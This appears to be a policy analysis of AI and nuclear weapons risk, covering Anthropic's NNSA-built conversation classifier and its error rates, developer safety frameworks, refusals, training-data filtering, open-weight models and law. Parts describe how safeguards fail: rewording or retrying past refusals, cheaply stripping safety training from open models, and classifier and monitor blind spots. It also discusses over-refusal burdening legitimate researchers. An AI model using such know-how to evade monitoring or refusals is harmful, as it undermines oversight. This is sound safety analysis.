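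A yes would need a clear definition. Under Biden's memorandum, corrective action included steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data, so a yes might mean that a model gave dangerous help or only that the Department wanted tighter handling of some files. Officials would also have to publish on a fixed schedule, whatever they had found, because otherwise a missed announcement would amount to a yes. They would have to withhold a yes until the developer had fixed the problem, because hostile users could learn from it which model to try. No developer can fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so officials might reasonably refuse to publish at all for those models.

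An overall measure of uplift would be even more informative. Cleared specialists could mark work by people who had the model and by people who had only a search engine, without knowing which was which. Officials could then publish the difference for each type of user in broad bands, such as none, small or large. Scale AI, a company that works with CAISSI, set a partial precedent in chemistry. It tested about 30 models on 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and published the scores but not the questions. Scores were generally about 50%, and 67% for the best models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test measured accuracy rather than uplift, and it was not built on nuclear secrets, so the NNSA would have to publish less detail.

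The value of a reassuring result depends on the quality of the test. Officials could say which model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, whether they had trained it further, and roughly how many specialists worked on the test and for how long. These details would not reveal whether the testers found anything serious, but they would show whether a negative result came after a month of determined work or a single afternoon.

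The public would still have to trust the people who wrote the summary. For the hacking tests, Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and work with the relevant agencies, act as independent assessors. A similar body with nuclear clearances could read the NNSA's full results and say whether the published summary was fair. Its members would have to keep the same secrets, but they would have less reason to defend the NNSA's methods.

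## How the nuclear-conversation classifier works and how often it errs

In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones. It is the only part of their joint work for which either has published test figures. In a test, it sorted 96% of conversations correctly. That figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier works in real use, because hardly any of Claude's users are trying to build a bomb.

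### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

The classifier is based on a list of risk indicators that the NNSA wrote to share with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the list helps distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither organization has published the list, because people could then word their questions to avoid detection.

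Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, but the company doesn't explain how. Developers usually either train a model on many labelled examples or give a language model written criteria to apply. Either kind of classifier can score each conversation, and the developer sets the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more concerning conversations but also flags more innocent ones, so the error rates depend partly on which mistake the developer considers worse.

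The NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on made-up (synthetic) prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from the NNSA's examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether they matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

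The NNSA's check makes the results more credible, because Anthropic's staff could easily have misjudged which nuclear questions are worrying. But the classifier was built from a list that the NNSA could share, so it may miss risks that the NNSA had to keep secret. A question that looks like ordinary engineering to Anthropic might alarm a weapons designer, who might be unable to explain why without revealing a secret.

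### The test results

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, so it labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed are false negatives. A false positive is a benign prompt that the classifier flags. Axios at first confused the two, reporting that the classifier had labelled benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected the story.

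Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts were concerning, but the percentages are enough to work it out. Every error was a missed concerning prompt. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 5.2% of *c* must equal the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong:

0.052 × *c* = 0.038, so *c* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. With so few misses, the true miss rate on prompts of this kind could be between roughly 3% and 9%.

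The perfect score on benign prompts is weak evidence of a very low false positive rate, because the test included only about 80 of them. If the classifier's true false positive rate is *f*, its chance of making no mistakes on 80 benign prompts is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate is below about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still have had a 45% chance of a perfect score.

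Anthropic wrote that the results suggest the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Eighty prompts are too few to support that claim. To show that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 benign prompts, Anthropic would have to test it on about 30,000 of them without an error.

These calculations also assume that the prompts resembled real conversations. Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, which are easier to sort than borderline ones. It doesn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones already used to revise the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

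### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false flags if almost every conversation is benign. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives an example that assumes about 8% of real queries are malicious and a detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones. Of 100 queries, the detector would correctly flag about seven of the eight malicious ones and wrongly flag about nine of the 92 benign ones, so only 44% of its flags would be correct.

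That 8% covers malicious queries in general. Serious attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon must be far rarer, though nobody has published a figure. If, for illustration, one conversation in 100,000 were concerning, ten million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and a classifier that detects 94.8% of them would catch about 95. The number of false flags depends on the false positive rate.

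| False positive rate | False flags | Share of all flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% |

The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The results of Anthropic's test are consistent with every row of the table. At one minute per flag, reviewing the flags in the second row would take about 18 hours, and reviewing those in the last row would take about three years of full-time work. The base rate matters just as much. If only one conversation in a million were concerning, then at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, about 0.9% of flags would be correct instead of 9%.

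The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic. The classifier is meant to tell concerning nuclear conversations from benign ones, so the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects. Most people use Claude for other things, and the classifier is unlikely to flag those conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject and the classifier makes false positives only among those, even a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce about 370 false flags in ten million conversations, and about 21% of all flags would be correct.

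The 96.2% accuracy figure has little meaning outside the test. If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a program that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.999% accurate but miss every concerning one.

### Use on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running it on a percentage of Claude conversations, which it did not specify, and called it an experimental addition to its safeguards. If Anthropic picks conversations at random, that percentage limits how many concerning ones the classifier can catch. For example, a classifier that is run on 10% of conversations and detects 94.8% of the concerning ones among them will catch about 9.5% of all concerning conversations. Someone who had several such conversations would be more likely to be noticed.

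Anthropic describes the classifier as a way to monitor conversations and identify misuse, but doesn't say whether a flag stops Claude from answering or what happens to the user. These details affect how much a mistake matters. A false flag that only leads to a second check uses a little computing time, but one that blocks an answer could interrupt a nuclear engineering student's coursework.

Real conversations were harder to sort than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, people asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations as concerning. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The classifier's false positive rate can therefore rise suddenly when the news changes what people talk about.

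Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, in which an AI model summarises conversations and then reviews the summaries together. One person's questions about a nuclear site may look suspicious on their own. But if many people ask similar questions in the same week, and all of them mention the same air strike, they are probably responding to the news.

The second step is also easier than the first, because the conversations that reach it are much more likely to be concerning. In the second row of the table, the classifier produces 95 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. If the second step removed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 90 correct flags and ten false ones would remain, raising the share of correct flags from 9% to 90%. With the 370,000 false flags in the last row, the same second step would raise the share only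 to about 2%.

Those percentages are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real ones. The second step would remove fewer false flags if it tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. It could also discard a correct flag. For example, someone with bad intentions who asked questions during a news event could be mistaken for a curious reader. And it can't catch a harmful conversation that the classifier never flagged.

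Anthropic says the classifier has caught concerning content in real use, but its only example involves its own staff. Its red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, wrote deliberately concerning prompts for routine tests, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This shows that the classifier worked outside the original test. But because the red teamers meant their prompts to be concerning, the example is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects people trying to avoid notice. Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifier has caught anyone who really wanted a weapon.

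Anthropic would struggle to find out how many concerning conversations the classifier misses. Staff could read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag, but if one in 100,000 of those is concerning, even a sample of 10,000 would have at least a 90% chance of containing none.

False positives are much easier to measure. Almost all conversations are benign, so the classifier's false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of conversations it flags. Anthropic must know that share or could easily find it. Publishing it would show outsiders roughly which row of the table applies, without revealing anything about the indicators.

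### Whether there was anything to guard against

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the AI Now Institute, objects to both the classifier and AI companies' access to nuclear data. She told WIRED that the classifier project assumes Anthropic's models will develop nuclear abilities that nobody has shown they have. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks.

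Khlaaf is right that the published tests don't show any model giving material help towards a nuclear weapon. The NNSA's findings are secret. The classifier can't show whether Claude gives such help, because it measures whether a conversation is concerning, not whether Claude's answers would be useful. It would be right to flag a conversation in which Claude answered an alarming question with nonsense.

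Anthropic's reply doesn't depend on Claude having these abilities now. A company that waited until a model gave serious help would have to build its defences while people were already using that model, and this classifier took many rounds of checking with a government agency. A warning about someone seeking a weapon could also be useful even if the model can't help them. But "future risks" could justify almost any precaution, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for expecting the risk. Khlaaf and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether a model trained on public text could eventually give serious help as its general reasoning improves, and the classifier's test results have no bearing on that question.

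Their disagreement also affects which of the classifier's mistakes matter. If Khlaaf is right and Claude has nothing dangerous to tell anyone, a missed conversation does little harm, and the main problems are false flags and the loss of privacy. If Claude could give serious help, a single missed conversation could matter more than thousands of false flags. Anthropic would then have good reason to lower the threshold, even though that would flag more innocent people.

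Anthropic wrote that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between being too cautious and too permissive, but it didn't say what error rates it would have considered acceptable. Four months earlier, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) had criticised this kind of omission in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military AI. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" from safety engineering and changed their meanings, and that these companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

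Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. A limit like Starr's would be hard to set for the classifier, since nobody knows how much harm a missed conversation would do. But Anthropic and the NNSA could have said in advance how many misses and false flags they would tolerate. The NNSA took part in the testing, so Anthropic did not judge the classifier alone, but the public had no say.

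### The classifier in 2026

It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses the classifier. President Trump's order of February 2026 applied only to federal agencies' use of the company's products, so it did not require Anthropic to switch the classifier off. The company already had the NNSA's list and could keep running the classifier without the agency's help.

Without that help, the classifier would probably get worse over time, because somebody has to update the indicators as models and users change, and only people with clearances can fully check the labels. The order did not end all cooperation between Anthropic and the government on testing. In June 2026 an American official said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on an exercise in which its Mythos model found weaknesses in classified computer systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities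 in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That exercise was about hacking, so it doesn't show that the nuclear work continued.

Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the classifier. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Reports of any company doing so are hard to find, though a company might prefer not to tell its users what it monitors. The Forum spent much of 2025 on preliminary research with nuclear security experts, but its January 2026 update is about a different danger, that AI could help people steal civilian nuclear material or sabotage nuclear facilities. A classifier designed to spot weapons development might not flag those conversations.

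Besides the software, another company would need the NNSA's indicators, or its own version of them, and someone qualified to check the labels. It would also have to test the classifier on its own users' conversations, because a false positive rate measured on Claude might not hold for a chatbot that people use differently. The classifier would be no use for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees those conversations.

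## How AI developers' policies treat nuclear risk

An AI company's own policy largely determines whether it must restrict a model that is good at nuclear weapons work. Most large AI developers publish such a policy. They pick a few dangerous abilities and usually set a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. They then test new models against these thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a threshold that covered nuclear weapons, but OpenAI dropped its threshold in April 2025 and Anthropic did the same in February 2026.

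### Seven policies compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists nuclear risk only as a subject for research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no nuclear threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* group nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* deals with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons. The tests in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* concentrate on biology, chemistry and hacking.

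| Developer | Version of the policy | Threshold covering nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | None; a "research category" |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Joint CBRN heading |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Joint CBRN heading |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Joint CBRN heading |
| Meta | February 2025 | None |
| xAI | August 2025 | None of its own |

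No company in the table has a separate threshold for nuclear weapons. Companies revise these policies often, so the older rows may be out of date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

A joint heading doesn't guarantee that a company will publish nuclear results, as Amazon's report on Nova Premier showed.

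### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked nuclear risk in a single category with chemical, biological and radiological risks. The 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked categories to a research category.

OpenAI measures tracked abilities whenever it deploys a model that the policy covers. If a model reaches the High level, the company won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For research categories, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen, work on better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. If a model turned out to have the nuclear ability, the "potential response" would be to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, but the policy doesn't require the company to withhold the model.

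OpenAI defines the nuclear ability as meaningfully enabling someone to develop or obtain a nuclear threat, or significantly speeding them up, while they remain undetected. The last condition seems to exclude a state that built an enrichment plant in full view of inspectors, even if a model saved it years of work.

OpenAI gives two reasons for the change. The first is that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. The second is that the knowledge needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Only the first is a reason to think the risk is low, because the second suggests that OpenAI can't tell how large the risk is.

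OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company doesn't say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. It meets the severity criterion, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The remarks about secrecy suggest that the problem is measurability. If so, the policy gives less protection against risks that the company knows little about.

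OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that, for other risks, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI has set no threshold because it can't find out whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI could reply that a threshold nobody at the company can test is an empty promise, and that caution makes more sense when test results are already close to the threshold. That is a fair reason not to invent a nuclear score, but the company could still have promised not to release a model if the NNSA, which can run the tests, reported a serious problem.

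### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had one set of thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its current policy has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, where "CB" stands for "chemical" and "biological".

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Neither threshold covers nuclear weapons, so a model could be excellent at designing them without reaching CB-1 or CB-2.

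Anthropic also has a threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, so the threshold could in principle cover the work of a nuclear laboratory. For now, the company tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess, and it will treat the threshold as met only on evidence from that field. It argues that automated AI research could by itself make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. This argument is reasonable for future models, but it doesn't help to establish what today's models can do for a weapons engineer.

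Anthropic gave no reason for removing nuclear weapons from its policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They suggest that the company may have come to think a nuclear catastrophe of this kind unlikely. Another possible reason is that Anthropic would find it hard to enforce a nuclear threshold by itself. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it wrote that it ran no nuclear tests of its own and that the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic has confirmed neither.

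Dropping the threshold did not remove Anthropic's other protections. Its usage policy, which bans weapons work, is a separate document, and the company can run its nuclear classifier regardless of what its scaling policy covers.

### What the model cards report

Anthropic's reporting changed at about the same time as its policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published shortly before the February change, has a short section on radiological and nuclear risks. That section shares a page with the section on chemical risks and the start of the one on biology, and the biology results take up about ten pages. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed the areas Anthropic had tested under the new policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, which is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

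The formal findings for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cover the same subjects and don't address nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 and concludes that it doesn't reach the higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomous research.

OpenAI's main finding about its Astra model, announced in August, was that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the announcement, named biological, chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement abilities, but not nuclear ones. Neither OpenAI's safety policy nor Anthropic's requires a nuclear result in the system card for Astra or Opus 5.5.

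### Usage rules and refusals

A company can restrict nuclear help without having a nuclear threshold. The easiest way is to ban such requests in its terms of use. The ban gives the company grounds to close an account, but it will do little to deter someone willing to break the law to build a bomb.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI says it does this for high-risk questions about building weapons and checks how well the refusals work. But refusals are unreliable. Anthropic tested its models on 61 harmful coding tasks related to hacking, ten times each, without the extra safeguards it adds to its products. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time and Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. If each attempt independently had an 81% chance of refusal, a person who tried five times would avoid a refusal at least once in about 65% of cases (1 − 0.81⁵). The true figure is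 probably lower for someone who only repeats a request, since a model tends to refuse the same requests every time, but people can also reword them. Models may refuse nuclear requests more reliably, because those are rarer and easier to recognise than hacking requests, which resemble ordinary security work.

A harder problem is that much of the help a weapons program needs has no obvious connection to weapons. Libya's engineers, for example, needed to get unfamiliar equipment working. A question about a faulty pump or a budget overrun gives a model no reason to refuse, and a model that refused all such questions would be of little use to anyone else. Refusals therefore work best against a novice who asks directly for a bomb design but has no fissile material to build one, and least against a state that needs help with many ordinary engineering problems.

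### Removing training data

Refusal training leaves knowledge of nuclear weapons in the model, as OpenAI's tests of o1 suggested. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by removing documents about the subject before training.

The best-known experiment is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material relevant to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. Filtering withstood this far better than training models only to refuse or to forget. But when the researchers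 put the relevant information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so web search or an uploaded document can undo much of the benefit.

All of this evidence comes from biology and from models far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed. With nuclear weapons, a developer without security clearances also doesn't know which sentences to remove. It could remove everything on enrichment and reactor physics, but the model couldn't help nuclear engineering students. A more precise filter would need a list from officials, and that list would itself be sensitive.

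In an experiment it described in August 2025, Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from a model's training data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, without noticeable damage to its other abilities. The reduction is useful, but most of the advantage remained, and the combined CBRN score doesn't show how much of the reduction came from nuclear questions.

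### Monitoring and limited access

Monitoring, which includes Anthropic's nuclear classifier, lets a company catch people whom the model didn't refuse. OpenAI describes the aim as stopping them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Monitoring works better against long projects than short ones. A team that uses a chatbot for three years gives the company many chances to notice, although it could spread its questions over several accounts. Someone who needs only one crucial answer may already have it by the time the company closes the account.

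A company can also decide who gets the most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model, released in September 2026. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in high-risk fields; the company's examples are biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which staff vet people individually before exempting them from the filters that block chemical and biological questions.

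Vetting can fail if a trusted user misuses the model or loses a password. It also doesn't protect against theft of the model's parameters. Such theft matters more for nuclear weapons than for most dangers, because the users best able to turn nuclear knowledge into a weapon are states, which also have the best hackers. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now only recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers, and no longer promises to reach that level on its own.

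OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. This is sound as long as the layers fail for different reasons. If a question is disguised well enough as civilian engineering, the model may answer it and the classifier may miss it for the same reason.

### The cost to legitimate users

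Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear weapons has a harmless reason, so restrictions mostly hinder these users. Published measurements of how often models wrongly refuse nuclear questions are hard to find, but other subjects give some idea of the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, which are broader than those on Opus 5, also limit biology research that could do good.

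On the hacking test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7% of a matching set of permitted ones. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%. Better training improved both figures, so a company doesn't always have to choose between safety and usefulness.

Refusals affect some people more than others. A physics student who gets a refusal can open a textbook and loses perhaps an hour. But a malicious user can open the same textbook, so the refusal does very little to prevent misuse. Engineers who work on reactor fuel lose more, because their questions overlap with the production of fissile material and the answers are harder to find elsewhere.

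Arms control researchers and journalists have the hardest time showing that their questions are legitimate. They ask how soon a particular government could produce enough material for a weapon, or whether an official's claim about a bombed plant is credible, and a government planning a weapon would ask much the same things. No classifier can distinguish researchers and journalists from such a government by wording alone. A researcher who stops using a model for fear of being reported also loses its help, even if nobody flagged the conversation.

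Vetted access would help people who work for a university or a large newspaper, but it would do little for a student abroad or an independent writer. Howard Morland, whose article led to the *Progressive* case, was a freelancer and would have struggled to pass such a check. The sensible course is to answer freely when the information is available in a library, and to reserve refusals and vetting for detailed questions about weapons. But a company without security clearance has to guess which questions are too detailed to answer freely.

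### Open-weight models

Classifiers, account bans and vetting depend on the company running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run a copy without these safeguards, so any remaining protection has to be in the parameters themselves.

Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, for less than $200. Adding knowledge that a model never learned is harder, which is why *Deep Ignorance* focused on open-weight models. But the paper's filtered models could still use information that somebody gave them, and the owner of a downloaded model can connect it to any collection of documents.

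A developer that plans to release a model's parameters should test what people could turn the model into with further training. OpenAI says its own tests should include such training when it plans to release the parameters. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI reused a filter that removed some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from the training data. It also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, but did not report training one this way for nuclear weapons. Meta's model card for Llama 4, another open-weight model, has a heading that covers CBRN and explosive materials, but the tests described under it concern chemical and biological weapons.

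Results of tests for nuclear risk are also hard to find from the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. The companies may have run tests that they haven't published. The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, but it is guidance rather than law.

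Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on other models can achieve. If an open-weight model will give an answer, another model's refusal to give the same answer protects nobody. For tracked risks, OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. The argument for relaxing restrictions applies only to help that the open-weight model can actually give, so restricting a much more capable model may still be worthwhile.

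### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all name nuclear weapons in their rules for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed ways a model could do this include giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that is available in substantially similar form from other public sources. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

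New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's 2025 version covered harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and listed the creation or use of a nuclear weapon as one of the causes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The code expects signatories to evaluate their models for these risks, but it doesn't specify what a nuclear evaluation should contain. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and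 reduce serious risks whether or not they sign.

Legal requirements have led Anthropic and OpenAI to cover nuclear weapons again after both companies had dropped them. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves legal requirements to separate compliance documents, and the company's compliance framework for California covers nuclear threats. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both California and the EU, and it lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one of four systemic risks.

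OpenAI names nuclear risk but has not set a threshold for it. It sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) abilities into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives minimal help compared with public information, or minor help to experts. A model reaches the middle tier if it helps novices create known "biological or chemical threats". It reaches the highest if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could carry out the whole production of a biological threat. The only example given of a new threat is biological. A model that gave a novice serious help with a known type of nuclear weapon would be too dangerous for the lowest tier but wouldn't fit the description of either of the others. OpenAI gives the same reasons for not setting a nuclear threshold as in its 2025 policy, and says it will keep researching the risk and consulting national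 security officials.

California's law may well permit this, because it requires companies to explain how they assess catastrophic risks but leaves the choice of tests mostly to them. It also lets them redact published documents to protect national security. European regulators may be unable to get the best evidence about a model's nuclear abilities, because it may be in the NNSA's classified files. Even if a company had seen those files, American law would ordinarily prevent it from handing them over.

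## Whether knowledge matters when nuclear material is scarce

When OpenAI dropped its nuclear threshold, the first reason it gave was that fissile material is hard to get. Many nuclear specialists reason in the same way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material.
2. Governments guard that material, and producing it is slow and expensive.
3. An AI model supplies information, not material.
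4. So a model's help changes little.

A nuclear weapon cannot be built without nuclear material. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recalls that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew before their first test that keeping any single "secret" would not stop the bomb from spreading. Governments have since based international nuclear policy on controlling material. International inspectors account for the nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons and check that nobody has diverted any of it.

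The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, has come to a similar view. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. In its summary, published in January 2026, the Forum said the "principal bottleneck" for anyone with malicious aims is getting good enough material, rather than dangerous knowledge. It concluded that strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

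The workshops did not examine whether a model could help with weapon design, because that requires classified information. The participants discussed the protection of material instead. Their view that knowledge matters less is therefore a general judgement about nuclear terrorism rather than a result of studying AI. The Forum doesn't report how many specialists took part or whether any of them disagreed. Its members also have an interest in the conclusion, because it would shift much of the work from AI companies to the owners of nuclear sites. But the National Academies committee had no such interest and also ranked knowledge below material.

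### Why a bottleneck is a misleading comparison

The slowest step can determine how long a state takes to build a nuclear weapon. If producing the nuclear material takes ten years, having a design ready after one year instead of three does not bring the weapon any closer.

Someone who wants a nuclear weapon must obtain material, reach a workable design and build the device. The chances of succeeding at each step multiply, so improving any of them improves the overall chance. In an invented example, a group with a 1% chance of obtaining material, a 30% chance of then reaching a workable design and a 50% chance of then building it would have a 0.15% chance overall.

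0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015

Such a group would succeed about once in 670 tries. If a model doubled the design chance to 60%, the overall chance would also double, to 0.3%, or about once in 330 tries. Someone could truthfully describe this as doubling the danger or as adding only 0.15 percentage points. The increase is small because material is scarce. If the group had a 10% chance of obtaining material, the same help would add 1.5 percentage points.

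Scarcity therefore limits the absolute gain but not the relative one, which depends on how much the group could do beforehand. If its design chance was already 90%, perfect knowledge would raise the overall chance only from 0.0045 to 0.005, a gain of 11%. A team like the one at Livermore, which produced a credible design without a model, is in roughly this position and would gain little however much material it had.

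In practice, an actor's chance of obtaining material is also related to its chance of having the knowledge to use it. States are the actors most likely to obtain material, and a state that can produce it usually has engineers who could manage a design. A lone person who knows almost nothing could gain the most from a model in relative terms, but will almost certainly never have any material. The worrying case is a group that has stolen or bought material but has few people who know what to do with it. Such a group would be rare, but a model might make a real difference to it.

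### Bunn's estimate of nuclear terrorism

Whether an extra 0.0015 is small enough to ignore depends on how often people try and how much harm a success would do. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) combines all of these in one formula. Bunn, a researcher at Harvard, wrote it long before there were chatbots, but the formula includes what they might change.

Bunn's example has two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to obtain a weapon or the material for one. That comes to about six attempts in ten years. A group might try to steal the material from outside, recruit someone on the staff, buy it on the black market or ask a state for it. Averaged over these routes, an attempt has a 20% chance of success. He then assumed a 40% chance that the group could turn what it obtained into a working weapon, and a 70% chance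 that it would deliver and detonate it.

Chance that one attempt leads to an attack: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

Chance of at least one attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.29

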